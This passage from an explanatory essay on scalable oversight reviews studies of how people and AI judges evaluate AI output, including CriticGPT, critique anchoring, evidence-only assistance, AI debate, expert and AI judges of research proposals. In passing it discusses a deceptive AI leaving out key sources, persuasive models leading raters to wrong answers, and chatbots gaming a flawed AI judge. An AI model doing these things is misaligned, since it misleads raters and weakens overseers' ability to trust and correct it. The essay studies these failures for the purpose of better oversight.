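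OpenAI's CriticGPT did the same for computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) reports that it caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. It also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had marked as flawless. This is direct evidence that raters' mistaken approval had entered the data and that a critic can remove some of it.

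Other evidence for CriticGPT is less convincing. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time, but this preference is itself a rating. CriticGPT invented some bugs, and evaluators might have liked its confident critiques of them. Human checking was still useful, because contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer invented ones.

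A critique is most useful when it turns a question the rater can't answer into one she can. If it says that a program crashes when the list is empty, she can test that herself, but if it says only that the program is unreliable, she has to trust the critic. A critic of the salt video could refer the viewer to the ingredients list on the box.

When a critique offers nothing to check, raters may adopt the critic's opinion. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a very small test in which four people read the same AI-written critique of a machine-learning conference submission and scored the submission 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had scored it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The paper says the critique may have anchored the four readers. A test with one submission can't show which set of scores was better, and the area chair recommended rejection both times.

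Four raters who rely on one critique are in the same position as Dietrich and List's jurors, and if the critique is wrong, they are likely to be wrong together. The narrower spread in their ratings would still look reassuring, because companies often take agreement between raters as a sign of good data.

### Evidence instead of a verdict

How an assistant presents its findings can matter as much as whether they are correct. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested several kinds of AI help for people checking factual claims, using examples where the AI wasn't very confident. Some showed the AI's verdict, and one showed only search results and the evidence the AI had selected from them.

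Evidence alone was the only kind of assistance that helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. It raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's hidden verdict was correct, and didn't change their accuracy when the verdict was incorrect. If the AI were right on 60% of such examples, showing the evidence would raise overall accuracy by about five points.

The paper suggests, plausibly, that this is because an AI can draw the wrong conclusion from sources that are still useful to a person. Showing the person only the evidence, without the AI's verdict, avoids passing on that mistake. But she still has to trust the AI's choice of sources, and a deceptive AI could leave out the important one.

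*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a similar result in court work. A court can grant a default judgment when a defendant fails to respond, but someone still has to check that the claim meets the legal requirements. Across 204 cases, reviewers were faster and 5.3 percentage points more accurate when they had an AI assistant that cited its sources. Their confidence rose only modestly and in line with their accuracy, unlike that of the people who read longer explanations in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment.

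This kind of help suits court papers, because the answer is somewhere in the file and a citation shows where. Helping people judge answers to open questions is harder. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people judged a chatbot's answers. In one, everybody could go online to check long answers by GPT-4, and one group also received guidance from GPT-4 on how to investigate its claims. The paper concludes that it is hard to give meaningful help to people who know that an AI is usually but not always right. Such people have good reason to accept an answer they can't fault, and doing so misleads them only in the minority of cases that the check is supposed to catch.

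### Two AIs that argue with each other

A single assistant can mislead a rater without anyone contradicting it. In a debate, two AI models defend opposite answers, and each can help its case by exposing the other's errors. The rater doesn't have to trust either model, but the method assumes that a false claim is harder to defend than to refute.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked human judges questions about stories the judges couldn't read. The debaters could read the stories, and software checked whether their quotations were genuine. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they answered without help. Judges became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters.

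That last finding is the opposite of Wen and colleagues' result, in which readers accepted more wrong answers from a more persuasive model. Nobody argued the other side in that experiment. In a debate, the advocate of the right answer also becomes more persuasive, and has better quotations to choose from.

Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models as the judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and covered more kinds of question. Judges were more accurate with debate than with a single AI adviser that had to argue for a randomly chosen answer. Debate also improved on judges answering alone when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, the results of that comparison were mixed.

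This suggests that debate helps mainly by getting hidden information to the judge, and helps less when the judge has the information but can't follow the reasoning. It suits the salt warning, because one genuine quotation from the label would largely settle the question. It is less suited to a false claim that both debaters believe, since neither will point out the error. Two copies of the same model can share such a belief because they learned from the same data.

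### Automatic checks and experts

For some products, a company can also replace the misled raters with an automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program. A persuasive explanation can't change the result of such a check. But the company then has to trust whoever wrote the tests, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment two simple tests were too few.

Experts can judge many things that no program can test. It is hard to find a better judge of what is in a box of salt than a chemist, who has the competence the viewer lacks and whose knowledge doesn't come from the video. YouTube already lets doctors' assessments of health videos override its surveys. The case for experts is weaker when they, like viewers, have no results to learn from.

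Research proposals are an example, since nobody knows how a project will turn out until it is done. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten researchers in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems, to judge 135 proposals written by an AI model. The researchers had between six months and four years of experience. Four of them scored each proposal from one to five, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues measured how often researchers who had not talked to each other preferred the same proposal.

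| Judgements included | Agreement with other researchers |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| Strong confidence only, after discussion | 68% |
| The final 92 pairs, which also had scores at least two points apart | 77% |

Agreement in the first row is close to the 50% expected by chance. If every pair had a right answer and the researchers' errors were independent, 53% agreement would mean that each researcher was right about 62% of the time, and 77% would mean about 87%. Shared errors would make the true figures lower. The 77% also covers only pairs on which one expert was confident and saw a wide gap, so it is weak evidence about agreement on a typical pair.

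Better information could resolve some of the disagreements, but not necessarily all. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such errors. In 23% the researchers had different expectations, for example about whether a technique would carry over to new situations, which only further research could settle. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently, and more facts wouldn't necessarily make them agree.

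A reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the experts nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion. The experts had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, which is much less than a funder would spend but far more than most people spend rating a video.

### AI judges

Unlike experts, AI judges are cheap enough to rate everything. But on the final 92 pairs, the best of 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' preferences only 60% of the time, and the other models' results were consistent with chance. Even the 60% could be luck, because with so few pairs, the best of 19 models guessing independently would score about that well nearly half the time. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort, which suggests some real ability.

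Some of the models' errors resemble those of human raters who reward length or an assertive tone. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs affected. Training a chatbot to score well with such a judge would probably produce proposals that answer the question neatly but are no better as research.

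Some evidence suggests that AI-written proposals already look better than they are. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts compared them with human-written papers published in 2026, without knowing which were which. The AI's proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Good presentation didn't mislead these experts, although their ratings of success were also only forecasts. A less careful judge might have relied on presentation alone.

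Agreement with experts is a limited standard for an AI judge, since a model that knew better than the ten researchers would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. But expert error can't explain the low scores. If the experts were right on 87% of the final pairs, a perfect judge would have agreed with them on 87% of those pairs.
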